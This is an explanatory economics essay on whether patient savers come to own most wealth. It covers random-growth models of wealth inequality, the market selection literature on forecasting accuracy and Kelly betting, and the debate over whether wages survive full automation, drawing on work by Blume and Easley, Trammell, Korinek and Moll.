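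### Why simple random growth is too slow

A stationary distribution describes where an economy is heading, but the economy may still be far from it. Gabaix and colleagues show that in models of this kind without a floor, the distribution as a whole approaches its long-run shape at the death rate. If 2% of people die each year, half the gap closes in about 35 years.

The top of the wealth distribution takes much longer to converge. In the example with growth of 1%, average wealth converges at d − g, or 1% a year, so it takes 69 years to get halfway to its long-run level. This takes 139 years with growth of 1.5%, and almost 700 with growth of 1.9%. Current inequality is therefore a worse guide to long-run inequality when an economy is closer to a takeover.

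The reason is that very large fortunes take a long time to build. Suppose there is no luck, and the growth rate of everyone's wealth rises from 1% to 1.5% a year. A newcomer then needs 200 years to become 20 times as rich as at the start. Until then, everyone above that level started under the old rate, so inequality among them does not change, although they are all getting richer faster. The economist Erzo Luttmer made the same point about companies. If a company's growth does not depend on its size (Gibrat's law), the largest firms should be extremely old, or in his words, "Gibrat implies 750-year-old firms."

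Gabaix and colleagues mainly study American incomes, whose top 1% share has risen rapidly since the 1970s. They raise the volatility of lasting wage changes in their model from 10% to about 16%, starting in 1973, and the model produces far too small a rise in inequality. (The gap is smaller if they count only wages.)

They then repeat the exercise for wealth. The after-tax return on capital has risen relative to economic growth since the late 1970s, so they put this change into a model with a volatility of 30%. Wealth inequality takes at least 26 years to cover half the distance to its new level, and the model cannot reproduce even the gradual rise that American household surveys show. With a volatility of 18%, the same formula gives 72 years.

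Inequality can change much faster if some people's fortunes persistently grow faster than others', or if growth rises with wealth itself. The Norwegian data show both patterns in returns. Patient savers' fortunes also persistently grow faster. If a group's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and nothing breaks up its fortunes, its share of wealth can double from 10% to 20% in 40 years.

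The recent rise in top wealth shares is probably not a sign that patient people are taking over. A permanent gap in patience would have been concentrating wealth long before the 1970s, so it doesn't explain why inequality began to rise then. Kasa and Lei (2017) similarly point out that in models of investment risk, something must have changed to cause the rise, and it is unclear what. Bach and colleagues also find that returns explain most of the historical increase in top wealth shares, which leaves less for differences in saving to explain.

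### Telling patience from luck

Luck makes it hard to tell who is patient by looking at who is rich. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and face separate risks with a volatility of 15%, and one fortune grows 2 percentage points a year faster because its owner is more patient. The patient owner has only a 62% chance of being richer after 10 years, rising to 75% after 50 years and 91% after 200. The chance rises because the effect of patience grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. If both owners lived forever, the patient one would therefore eventually be richer, but most owners die before patience outweighs luck.

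In *A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth*, Fernholz (2016) finds that inequality in a model with finite lives depends only on how much uninsured investment risk households take and how strongly wealth returns to the average. The model explains how unequal wealth is, but a takeover by patient people also depends on how much of the wealth they own.

Suppose one newcomer in ten is patient, everyone starts with the same wealth, and 2% of owners die each year without passing on their fortunes. On average, patient people's wealth grows 1% a year faster than the economy, and other people's grows at the same rate as the economy. Volatility is 15% for everybody, and there is no floor.

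| People with more than | Share of them who are patient |
|---|---|
| 10 times the starting wealth | 36% |
| 100 times | 66% |
| 1,000 times | 87% |

Patient people own only 18% of all wealth, and more than half of them have less than they started with. But a small fraction of them hold nearly all of the very largest fortunes, so someone who studied only billionaires would wrongly conclude that patient people had already taken over.

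The 18% does not depend on volatility, because good and bad luck cancel out in a large group. But it rises as the patient group's growth approaches the death rate, reaching 31% at 1.5% growth and 69% at 1.9%. Luck affects which people become rich, but only the breaking up of fortunes prevents patient people as a group from owning almost everything.

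## Check who forecasts best and who takes the right risks

Unlike luck, bad judgement does not average out across a large group of patient owners. If patient people bet on worse forecasts than others do, they lose wealth to the better forecasters, and these losses can exceed what they gain by saving more. They can also fall behind by taking too much or too little risk. Judging whether such mistakes could stop a takeover requires measuring them in the same units as a gap in discount rates.

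### The market selection hypothesis

Around 1950, critics of economic theory objected that managers lack the information they would need to maximize profits. Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) replied that competition favors firms that act as if they maximized profits, while other firms lose their resources. In the 1960s, Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied similar reasoning to investors. If some investors consistently forecast share prices better than others, Cootner argued, they accumulate wealth, and their forecasts gain weight in market prices. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis. (People often credit Friedman with the version about investors too, incorrectly according to Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*.)

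Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann challenged the hypothesis in 1990 and 1991. They showed that "noise traders", who act on worthless information or misjudge risks, can earn higher average returns than well-informed investors because they take more risk. Their second paper argues that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market. Blume and Easley (2008) point out in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that this paper fixes prices in advance, so the traders are not really trading with each other. If overconfident traders did own most of a market, their beliefs would move its prices, and better-informed investors might profit by betting against them.

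### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose people can bet on each toss of a fair coin, and a bet that pays one pound if it wins costs 50 pence. With logarithmic utility, an agent who thinks heads has a 60% chance puts 60% of its savings on heads and 40% on tails. Each pound it saves becomes £1.20 after heads and 80 pence after tails, so after one head and one tail it has 96 pence. An agent who knows the coin is fair puts half on each side and always gets its pound back.

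Blume and Easley work out what happens when many such agents bet against each other. The price of a bet on heads is the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth. When one agent's wealth is divided by another's, the price cancels, and each toss changes the ratio as follows:

new ratio of A's wealth to B's = old ratio · (β of A ÷ β of B) · (chance A gave the outcome ÷ chance B gave it)

If both agents have the same discount factor β, this is Bayes' rule for revising the odds between two theories after seeing new evidence. Wealth therefore moves toward people whose theories fit the evidence.

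Over many tosses, the agent with the highest survival index pulls ahead:

survival index = ln β − Σ p(s) · ln[p(s)/q(s)]

Here s is a possible outcome, p(s) is its true probability, and q(s) is the probability the agent gives it. The sum is the relative entropy, which measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the truth. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise.

Now suppose the coin is fair and people bet on it once a year. An agent with a β of 0.98 thinks heads has a 57% chance, while a rival with a β of 0.97 knows the chance is 50%. The first agent gains about 1.03% a year on its rival through patience and loses 0.99% through its error, so they roughly tie. If the first agent instead thinks heads has a 60% chance, it loses 2.04% a year through its error, and its fortune shrinks by about 1% a year relative to its rival's until almost nothing is left.

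The table shows what various errors cost, in percentage points of discount rate.

| Believed chance of heads | Cost with one bet a year | Cost with one bet a month |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| 55% | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 57% | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 24.5 |

The wealth lost to a forecasting error rises with the square of the error, so small errors hardly matter unless people bet on them often. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If the true chance of an event is 50%, someone who believes it is 60% one year and 40% the next still loses 2% a year. The gains from patience build up each year, while the losses from errors build up with each bet, so accuracy matters more when people can bet on many separate events.

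Luck hides these differences for a long time. If the two agents start with equal wealth, the one who believes the chance is 60% still has a 31% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses and a 5% chance after 1,000.

### Why only patience and accuracy matter in complete markets

The survival index does not depend on logarithmic utility. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, lets agents choose how much they save and finds that, among those with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that when markets are complete, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives, meaning whose share of consumption does not go to zero.

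In complete markets, everyone pays the same price today for a pound that arrives only after a particular series of events. An agent buys such pounds until

price ∝ β^t · believed probability · marginal utility

Suppose an impatient or mistaken agent's β^t times its believed probability shrinks toward zero relative to another agent's. Its marginal utility must then grow without limit relative to the other's. If the economy's total consumption is bounded, nobody's marginal utility can fall to zero, so the first agent's marginal utility must itself grow without limit and its consumption must shrink to zero. This extends Bewley's complete-markets result to people who disagree about the future.

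A patient agent can take over even if its beliefs are wrong. If the rival in the coin example had a β of 0.96, the agent who believes heads has a 57% chance would end up with all the wealth, and the price of a bet on heads would settle at 57 pence. The accuracy of prices therefore doesn't show whether patient agents have taken over.

Ignorance matters less than lasting error, because people can learn. Blume and Easley show that among equally patient agents who all learn the truth, those who have to estimate more unknowns still lose everything, but very slowly. Even a small advantage in patience eventually outweighs this loss. Suppose the agent with a β of 0.98 starts out thinking that every possible bias of the coin is equally likely. After 100 yearly tosses, its mistakes have typically reduced its wealth relative to the rival who always knew the truth by a factor of six or seven, while its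 greater patience has raised it by a factor of 2.8. It typically catches up after about 220 years and then keeps pulling ahead.

Two agents with equal survival indices both survive. Suppose two equally patient agents bet on a fair coin, and one thinks heads has a 57% chance while the other thinks 43%. While they are equally rich, their errors cancel and a claim that pays £1 on heads is priced correctly. But the ratio of their wealth wanders with no tendency to return to equality, and Blume and Easley show that each agent will own nearly everything again and again. The price therefore swings between about 43 and 57 pence. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which compares different ways of learning in a complete market, uses a stricter definition under which neither agent would count as a survivor, because an agent's share must stay above some fixed positive level.

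### How much risk a patient owner should take

In 1992, before Sandroni allowed people to choose how much to save, Blume and Easley studied the case where everybody follows the same saving rule. According to Sandroni's summary, those who maximize the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes eventually hold all wealth. If nobody does this, the most accurate forecasters do not necessarily prosper most.

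John Kelly had proposed the same rule for gamblers in 1956. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a correct bet on either side pays double. Kelly's rule is to bet 60% of one's money on heads and 40% on tails, which earns 4% per toss on average. An overconfident gambler who bets 80% on heads and 20% on tails earns 12% on average. But after 100 tosses, a gambler following Kelly's rule has typically grown their money more than sevenfold, while the overconfident gambler has typically lost more than 99.9% of theirs. High average returns are therefore poor evidence that someone will survive.

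De Long and his co-authors reply that noise traders can still thrive as a group, because a few very lucky ones make up for the rest. Blume and Easley show that this requires an infinite number of traders, since the share of any fixed number eventually goes to zero. But the reply is partly right over shorter periods. If each overconfident gambler bets on a separate coin, a thousand of them together keep pace with the 12% average for about 44 tosses, and a million for about 87. At one bet a year, that could be a lifetime, but most takeovers take much longer.

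The same reasoning applies to ordinary investments. Suppose a safe asset earns 2% a year, and shares earn 6% on average with a volatility of 20%. The middle column shows the average return an investor with logarithmic utility would have to expect from shares to choose each portfolio.

| Wealth in shares | Expected average return on shares | Typical growth before spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
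| 50% | 4% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 6% | 4% |
| 150% (partly borrowed) | 8% | 3.5% |
| 200% (partly borrowed) | 10% | 2% |
| 300% (partly borrowed) | 14% | −4% |

An owner who holds only the safe asset has to spend 2 percentage points less of its wealth each year than one who holds only shares to keep up. So does an owner who borrows to double its exposure to shares.

The effect of excessive caution depends on how an owner decides how much to save. In Sandroni's and Blume and Easley's models of complete markets, cautious people choose their saving rate together with their portfolio, so their attitude to risk doesn't affect whether they survive. But many institutions don't choose their saving rate this way. If the law fixes a foundation's payout, the foundation is closer to the 1992 setting and can lose its share of wealth by investing too cautiously, however patient its trustees are.

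### Copying the market

A patient agent can avoid most of the losses from bad forecasts by betting at market odds instead of making its own forecasts. Suppose a foundation with a β of 0.98 always does this. If a bet on heads costs 53 pence, it puts 53% of its savings on heads and 47% on tails, and gets exactly its savings back whatever happens. If everyone else has a β of 0.97, the foundation's share of wealth rises every year, even if all the others know the coin's true odds. Starting with 1% of all wealth, it owns half after about 450 years, just as it would if everybody agreed on the odds.

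Patient agents who know their own limits can roughly avoid betting on their own forecasts by buying a fund that holds the whole market. The need to forecast well is therefore only a weak barrier to these agents taking over all wealth, but it is a stronger barrier to patient agents who trust their own judgement too much.

Because the foundation's bets follow the price, the price depends only on the beliefs of people who make their own forecasts. If the foundation owned 99.9% of all wealth and everyone else thought heads had a 57% chance, a bet on heads would cost 57 pence. More generally, selection can have a different outcome when agents' beliefs depend partly on the market consensus. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* studies this possibility because ordinary selection favors the single most accurate agent and so loses the accuracy that comes from averaging opposite errors.

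*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) shows that irrational traders can affect prices significantly even when their wealth has become negligible. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) explains that survival depends on the size of a trader's share of consumption, while influence on prices depends on how much that share fluctuates. If a small trader's consumption swings widely, everyone else's must swing the other way, which affects what they will pay for insurance.

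The later paper defines influence more strictly and, unlike the earlier one, lets traders consume along the way. Under these conditions, inaccurate forecasters lose both their share and their influence if there is an upper limit on either total consumption or relative risk aversion (θ, the speed at which marginal utility falls as consumption rises). If risk aversion rises without limit as people get richer, inaccurate forecasters may keep a substantial share, because large differences in marginal utility then correspond to small differences in consumption. Two agents can therefore disagree more and more and still consume similar amounts.

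### What economic growth adds

The simple survival index assumes that total consumption has an upper limit. Without one, the speed at which marginal utility falls also matters. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, finds that an investor survives only if no one else has a lower index, which combines patience, accuracy and relative risk aversion. Yan's index counts handicaps, so the lowest one wins, whereas Blume and Easley's highest one does. In an example with steady growth, Blume and Easley's version is equivalent to ranking agents by

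ρ + relative entropy + θ · g

where g is the growth rate of the economy and the lowest total wins. For an agent with correct beliefs, this is simply the interest rate at which its consumption grows as fast as the economy. Its consumption grows at (r − ρ)/θ, which equals g when r is ρ + θ · g. The agent who can keep up at the lowest interest rate takes over.

Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year. A patient agent with a ρ of 1% and a θ of 3 needs an interest rate of 7% for its consumption to keep up with the economy, while a less patient agent with a ρ of 3% and a θ of 1 needs only 5%. The less patient agent takes over, and the interest rate settles at 5%. The patient agent's consumption still grows by 1.3% a year, but its share of total consumption goes to zero. The less patient agent could believe that a fair coin had almost a 60% chance of landing heads, bet on it every year, and still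 roughly tie with the patient agent. Without growth, the patient agent would easily take over instead.

A high θ also means that people want to spend more today if they expect to be richer later, and this holds the patient agent back in a growing economy. The effect is not a reward for taking risks, since Blume and Easley note that it would also occur in an economy with no uncertainty. If everyone has the same θ, growth adds the same amount to every total, so it does not change their ranking.

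### When nobody can bet against a mistake

Accurate forecasters can take wealth from others only if there is a market where they can bet on their forecasts. Blume and Easley give an example in which two savers can buy only one asset. The asset doubles their money each period, but one saver wrongly expects it to triple. Both have a θ of one half, so they save more when they expect a higher return. Given their discount factor, the informed saver invests a quarter of its wealth and the optimist invests three eighths. The informed saver's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to less than 2% in ten periods.

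This result depends mainly on the missing market. If the informed saver could bet on the size of the return, the optimist would lose heavily. The result also requires a θ below 1. With logarithmic utility, both would save the same fraction whatever they expected, and with a θ above 1, the optimist would save less. Someone who saw only the two savers' behavior would probably conclude that the optimist was more patient.

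Pessimism can have a similar effect if people can't insure their wages. By the rule of thumb for precautionary saving, a household with hardly any savings and a 10% risk to its consumption saves as if its discount rate were 1 percentage point lower. If it wrongly believed the risk was 15%, it would save as if the rate were 2.25 points lower. It wouldn't lose money betting on this mistaken belief, because there is no market for such bets.

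Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay studied an economy whose only assets are money and one risky asset. Blume and Easley report that a patient agent with correct beliefs can lose everything in this economy. Some agent often does lose everything, but beliefs don't determine which one. Missing markets therefore make it harder to predict who will end up with the capital, rather than simply protecting people who forecast badly.

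Limits on borrowing are one reason why markets are incomplete. In *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Rieger (2018) finds in numerical simulations that people with wrong expectations survive when they can borrow only against collateral. As in Becker's steady state, people cannot lose future wages on bets if they cannot pledge them. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) weigh the benefits of restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs when people disagree.

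### When caution and patience are separate

*Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) separates people's dislike of risk from their reluctance to shift spending between years, which θ otherwise measures together. In complete markets with economic growth, people with less accurate beliefs can then coexist with better forecasters, or even take over, for a broad range of plausible values of the two.

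QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on this paper, divides the effect of optimism into three parts. Optimists hold more risky assets and earn the extra return that these usually pay, but the added volatility slows the growth of their wealth. They may also save more or less than others because they expect higher returns. With standard preferences, the combined effect always puts less accurate agents at a disadvantage, but it may not when the three effects can vary independently.

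Suppose everyone has a relative risk aversion of 5 and spends the same fraction of wealth whatever return they expect. The economy's growth has a volatility of 3% a year, and one agent overestimates average growth by 0.6 percentage points. The lecture's formulas imply that this optimist's wealth typically grows 0.4 percentage points a year faster than the others' while the optimist is poor. The others are so cautious that they take only a fifth of the risk they would take under Kelly's rule. Optimism leads the agent to take more risk, which brings it closer to that rule.

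As the optimist gets richer, it borrows more to buy the risky asset, which pushes up the safe interest rate until safe loans earn more than the risky asset does on average. An informed agent can then bet against the risky asset, and one with little wealth gains 0.24 points a year on the optimist, so neither can drive the other out. If the optimist overestimated growth by only 0.3 points, it would stay ahead even when rich and eventually take over all the wealth.

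Both agents in these models have the same discount rate, so the results do not show that forecasters of different quality would coexist if they also differed in patience. In the example, spending depends only on wealth and the discount rate, so a difference of half a percentage point in discount rates would let the more patient agent take over, whichever one it is. This kind of coexistence is therefore a weak barrier against a much more patient agent.

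### Estimating the cost in practice

It is very hard to tell from past returns whether an investor's forecasts are correct. If shares have a volatility of 20%, a century of data gives their average return with a standard error of 2 percentage points. An investor who expects 8% when the true average is 6% could therefore go a lifetime without clear evidence of the mistake. But the table of portfolios shows that this error costs only half a percentage point a year, so a patience advantage of 1 point would outweigh it.

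Portfolios are usually more informative than forecasts. If the market as a whole is close to the portfolio that Kelly's rule recommends, a simple approximation gives the growth an owner loses by holding something else:

yearly cost ≈ (volatility of the difference between the owner's return and the market's)² ÷ 2

A difference with a volatility of 5% reduces growth by about an eighth of a percentage point a year, one of 10% by half a point and one of 30% by 4.5 points. A patient family with most of its money in one company could easily face the 30% figure, while a foundation that holds a broad index fund loses almost nothing.

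The approximation fails if most investors are much more cautious than Kelly's rule recommends, as in the example with optimists. An owner who takes more risk than the market may then grow their wealth faster than the market grows, so one should estimate the expected return on the extra risk before calling it a mistake.

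## Check whether wages survive automation

People who lose their savings through impatience or bad forecasts can still work. If they can't borrow against their future wages, they can keep consuming out of those wages even if others come to own all the capital. But this protects them only to the extent that labor pays, and automation could make wages very low. Whether wages survive depends on how easily machines can replace workers and what the owners of the machines still want other people to do.

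### How more capital raises wages

Suppose a delivery company has ten drivers and five vans. A sixth van would be very useful, but an eleventh would sit unused. Each van the company adds lowers what the next one can earn and raises what the company would pay for another driver.

How strong this effect is across a whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of renting capital, firms increase capital per worker by ε percent. Read the other way round, a 1% increase in capital per worker lowers the rent on capital relative to wages by 1/ε percent, so

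change in (capital income ÷ labor income) ≈ (1 − 1/ε)% for each 1% of extra capital per worker

If ε, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is below 1, the two are gross complements. As capital accumulates, the rent on each unit of capital then falls proportionally faster than the capital stock grows, so capital's share of income shrinks. If ε is above 1, the two are gross substitutes, and capital's share rises toward 100% as capital accumulates.

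The table shows what happens if capital per worker grows a hundredfold with unchanged technology, starting from a capital share of one third.

| Elasticity | Capital share | Wage compared with before | Rent per machine compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.2 times | 0.02% |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 5% |
| 2 | 83% | 4 times | 40% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 98% | the same | the same |

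In the first row, people own a hundred times as many machines but earn about 2% as much from them in total. In the third row, labor's share of income falls from 67% to 17%, yet the wage quadruples, so a falling labor share isn't evidence that workers are getting poorer. More generally, Trammell and Korinek (2023) show in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if capital and labor are the only inputs and doubling both doubles output, adding capital can't lower the average wage.

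### When returns stop falling

In the baseline, the interest rate falls until only the most patient agents want to hold capital. This may not happen if the elasticity is above 1, because the rent per machine then levels off. At an elasticity of 2 in the table, the rent never falls below a third of its starting level, however many machines people build.

Capital can grow forever only if that floor is high enough. In the two-household economy from earlier sections, a machine must earn 8% of its cost each year, 5% to cover wear and 3% for its patient owner. The floor is only a third of that, about 2.7%, so accumulation stops even though capital and labor are gross substitutes. But if automation let each machine do the work of more than three old ones, the floor would rise above 8%. Capital could then keep growing, and the labor share would fall toward zero.

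In the extreme case, machines can do everything workers can, including building more machines. The interest rate then depends on how many machines each one can build in a year, and saving alone makes the economy grow.

In 2019, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out a limit to such growth. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, and machines are a poor replacement for it, output eventually stops growing and nearly all income goes to landowners. This limit seems distant, since Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5% and see no appreciable rise. It also wouldn't stop wages from falling. If robots are perfect substitutes for workers and only robots improve, wages fall toward zero because workers share the same land with more and more robots. The limit wouldn't necessarily stop patient savers either, since they can buy land as well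 as machines.

### How better robots can lower wages

Wages can fall even without a shortage of land. Suppose owners can use a machine either as a robot that works alone or as equipment that helps a worker. If robots become more productive, owners turn equipment into robots until both uses earn the same return. Workers then have less equipment, so their wages fall. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, doubling robots' productivity lowers wages by 29%. Workers would have to become 41% more productive to keep the same wages.

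Korinek and Stiglitz, among others, have considered steering technology so that labor stays in demand. Trammell and Korinek doubt this could work permanently. As long as someone can build a robot that does all work, even at a high price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying.

### Who owns everything after full automation

In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew the consequences for wealth in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. By full automation, they mean that machines can produce every good, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps even for high wages, but nobody would need their labor to produce what people value. The argument has four premises:

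1. Until now, capital and labor have been gross complements, so saving by the rich has lowered returns and raised wages.
2. Full automation will make them gross substitutes, and nearly all income will go to owners of capital.
3. Some people will keep saving more of their income than others, or earning higher returns.
4. Neither taxes nor shocks, such as wars and spendthrift heirs, will keep breaking up fortunes.

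So almost everything will eventually belong to people who were rich at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, and within that group, to those who save the most and invest for long-run growth.

The second premise alone would make incomes extremely unequal. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would also be about 0.75. But poorer people own different assets from richer people. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly ordinary houses, which are of little use to an automated economy. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel therefore think the coefficient for income could reach something like 0.95. The highest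 recorded in any country so far is 0.63.

Inequality would then stay at that level if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The third premise makes inequality keep growing, and it matters more without wages because nobody can catch up by working. Today, young people build up savings from their pay, and founders of successful companies overtake old fortunes. Poor countries similarly grow by giving their workers better equipment, but Korinek and Stiglitz noted that this stops helping once machines don't need the workers.

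### An economy without wages

Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, earn no wages and have logarithmic utility. The interest rate is constant at 20%, and their discount rates are 1% and 5%, so their wealth grows by 19% and 15% a year. After a century, the less patient agent owns 1.8% of their combined wealth, although its wealth has grown by a factor of 3.3 million. If the interest rate were 1% instead, its share would be the same, but its wealth would have fallen by 98%.

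Initial wealth matters less than the essay suggests by emphasizing who is richest at the transition. If the less patient agent started out a hundred times richer, the more patient one would still catch up after about 115 years. But someone who starts with nothing can't catch up, however patient they are, because even a 20% interest rate would earn them nothing.

Having too little can be almost as bad. Suppose a person needs £20,000 a year to live. At 20% interest, £100,000 pays for this forever. Someone who starts with £110,000 has about £650,000 after 20 years, while someone who starts with £90,000 has nothing left after 12.

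In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (June 2026), Patel discussed these questions with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. Trammell argued that if capital becomes productive enough to replace most workers, either interest rates will be very high or automated goods will quickly get cheaper, so even small savings will buy a lot. In the example, if the cost of living fell by 10% a year, the amount needed would drop from £100,000 to about £67,000. This is a good reply for people with some savings, but about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

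These people would depend on transfers. Trammell notes that if capital alone drives growth, a flat consumption tax with its revenue shared equally would not discourage saving. It would also not prevent a few people from ending up with all the capital. Like wages in Becker's steady state, the payments would protect people's consumption but not their ownership, and people could likewise lose them if the law let them pledge future payments to lenders. The payments would also depend on whoever governs, which is why Imas prefers giving people shares of capital that they own outright.

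### How far the labor share would fall

Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, labor's share goes to zero only if capital grows without limit. For that to happen, returns must stay above what is needed to cover depreciation and compensate savers for waiting, however much capital accumulates. If returns fall below that level, the capital share might settle at 60% or 80%.

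The objection is correct, since the example with an elasticity of 2 shows that gross substitution isn't enough by itself. Albrecht's further point about obsolescence is less convincing. The same progress that lets machines replace people makes last year's machines outdated, so he suggests that cutting-edge hardware might lose 30% of its value each year. With another 3% to compensate investors for waiting, the hardware would have to earn 33% a year.

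But obsolescence lowers a machine's value because new machines are getting cheaper, which also makes the next investment easier to justify. Suppose a machine costs £100, its price falls by 25% a year, and wear and the return investors require for waiting add another 8%. The machine must earn £33 in its first year to be worth buying. Four years later, a new machine of the same kind costs about £32 and must earn only about £10. If each machine keeps earning £12 a year however many there are, obsolescence delays capital accumulation but doesn't stop it.

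Albrecht's outcome is also not clearly better for the less patient. He assumes that savers supply any amount of capital at a return equal to a fixed rate of impatience. If people differ in patience, this assumption leads to Becker's steady state, where the less patient keep their wages but lose all their capital, instead of owning wealth that grows more slowly than other people's.

The two sides also disagree about taxing capital. Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying, because savers would reduce their capital until their after-tax return rose back to its old level. In the two-household economy, a 25% tax on net capital income raises the pre-tax interest rate from 3% to 4% and lowers wages by about 6% in the long run. Even if workers received all the revenue, it wouldn't quite cover their loss. The argument is strong as long as most people live on wages. After full automation,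 workers would have little wage income left to lose, although Trammell concedes that the tax would then slow growth across the whole economy.

### Services that people want from people

Imas doubts the second premise for a different reason. In what he calls the relational sector, part of a product's value is that a human was involved. This sector can include doctors as well as dancers and singers. A machine might do all of a doctor's paperwork and most of the diagnosis, while patients still pay more to hear the result from a person.

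In Patel's conversation with the two economists, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if an AI had. Learning that there were 500 copies greatly lowered their bids for the human-made print but didn't change their bids for the AI one. If people pay for a connection with a particular artist, human work stays scarce because that artist can't serve everybody.

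Whether this keeps the labor share up depends on how quickly people stop wanting more automated goods. If that happens soon after the goods become plentiful, the prices of these goods fall faster than their quantities rise, and spending moves to human services. Something like this has happened with computing, where the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while computing's share of spending has fallen.

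Trammell replied that a Mongolian centuries ago might have predicted that automation would soon give everyone enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and that people would then spend all their money on singers. Instead, inventors kept adding new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. He expects this pattern to continue, although he thinks it could go either way.

Trammell's second reply is about patience. People who never tire of what capital can produce, for example because they want to explore the universe, have more reason to save than people who eventually have enough. In the long run they own most of the wealth, so their tastes determine what money is spent on. Imas answered that rich people have historically accumulated wealth to win admiration and then spent it, often on things like libraries. But Trammell's argument needs only a few exceptions. He thinks some already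 exist but haven't taken over because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

Patient owners can reduce the labor share even if they like human services as much as anyone. Suppose everyone spends 30% of their consumption on such services, investment needs no labor, and output is 20% of total wealth each year. If the owners discount the future at 5% and have logarithmic utility, they consume 5% of their wealth each year, so wages are 1.5% of wealth and 7.5% of income. If owners with a discount rate of 1% replace them, wages fall to 1.5% of income. Those wages would still grow by 19% a year, as fast as the owners' wealth, so workers could eventually afford huge quantities of automated goods even with a share of income close to zero.

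Imas declines to forecast whether wages will survive automation, because for most kinds of work nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human involved.

### What partial automation does to wages and wealth

Automation can concentrate wealth long before it is complete. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, model households that save until some misfortune wipes out their wealth, after which they start again with only their wages. The misfortune could be a failed business, an heir who spends everything or a death without heirs. If it strikes with a yearly chance of p, the interest rate settles where

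r − ρ = p · θ · (net capital share)

Here ρ includes the chance of losing everything, θ is again how fast marginal utility falls, and the net capital share is capital's share of income after depreciation. All wealth in this economy ultimately comes from saved wages. The more capital the economy uses relative to labor, the faster households must build up savings between these losses, and they will do so only for a higher return.

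With a p of 4.5% and a θ of 2, raising the net capital share from 20% to 40% doubles the gap between r and ρ from 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points. In the simplest version of the model, the Pareto exponent of wealth, including future wages, is 1 divided by the net capital share, so the same increase lowers it from 5 to 2.5. As the net capital share approaches 100%, the exponent approaches 1, where the distribution of wealth can no longer stabilize.

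Moll and his co-authors apply a richer version of their model to the United States, where the capital share of nonfinancial companies rose from 34.5% in 1980 to 42.8% in 2014. They assume that the automation of routine jobs caused the whole increase. Under that assumption, the inverse of the Pareto exponent for income rises from 0.54 to 0.65, which is 70% to 75% of its observed increase. Real wages fall by 10% for workers at the 25th percentile and rise by 7% at the 95th. Total income falls by 5% to 10% in the lower half of the distribution and rises by 55% for the top 0.1%. In the simple version, the return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%, and the average wage falls by 1%.

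If misfortunes never happened, the interest rate would always return to the discount rate, and all the gains from automation would eventually go to workers. The same is true in Becker's steady state. The misfortunes that keep patient families from taking over all capital therefore also make automation more likely to lower wages.

The fall in wages depends on automation being only slightly better than the workers it replaces. Moll and colleagues assume that it cuts the cost of a task by 30%, which raises the productivity of the whole economy by about 2.5%. Any such gain must go either to workers or to owners of capital:

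productivity gain ≈ labor share × rise in wages + capital share × rise in the rent on capital

If capital's share of income is one third and the rental price of capital rises 10%, a 2.5% productivity gain leaves wages about 1% lower. A 10% gain would raise wages by 10%.

### What the evidence on wages can show

Nearly all the evidence suggests that capital and labor are still gross complements. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, by Michael Knoblach and colleagues, which finds that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. Countries with more capital per worker also tend to have lower capital shares, as the theory predicts when the elasticity of substitution is below 1. Another large review, by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, which Trammell and Korinek cite, supports the same conclusion.

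The evidence on the labor share is less clear. The capital share of American businesses outside farming has recently been as high as 44%, which leaves 56% for labor, but the capital share of the whole economy is lower and has changed less. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in the capital share comes from housing and from companies raising prices further above their costs. If so, Moll and his co-authors attribute too much of the rise to automation. Imas cites a study by Atkinson in which the labor share has not fallen once the accounting rules are held constant.

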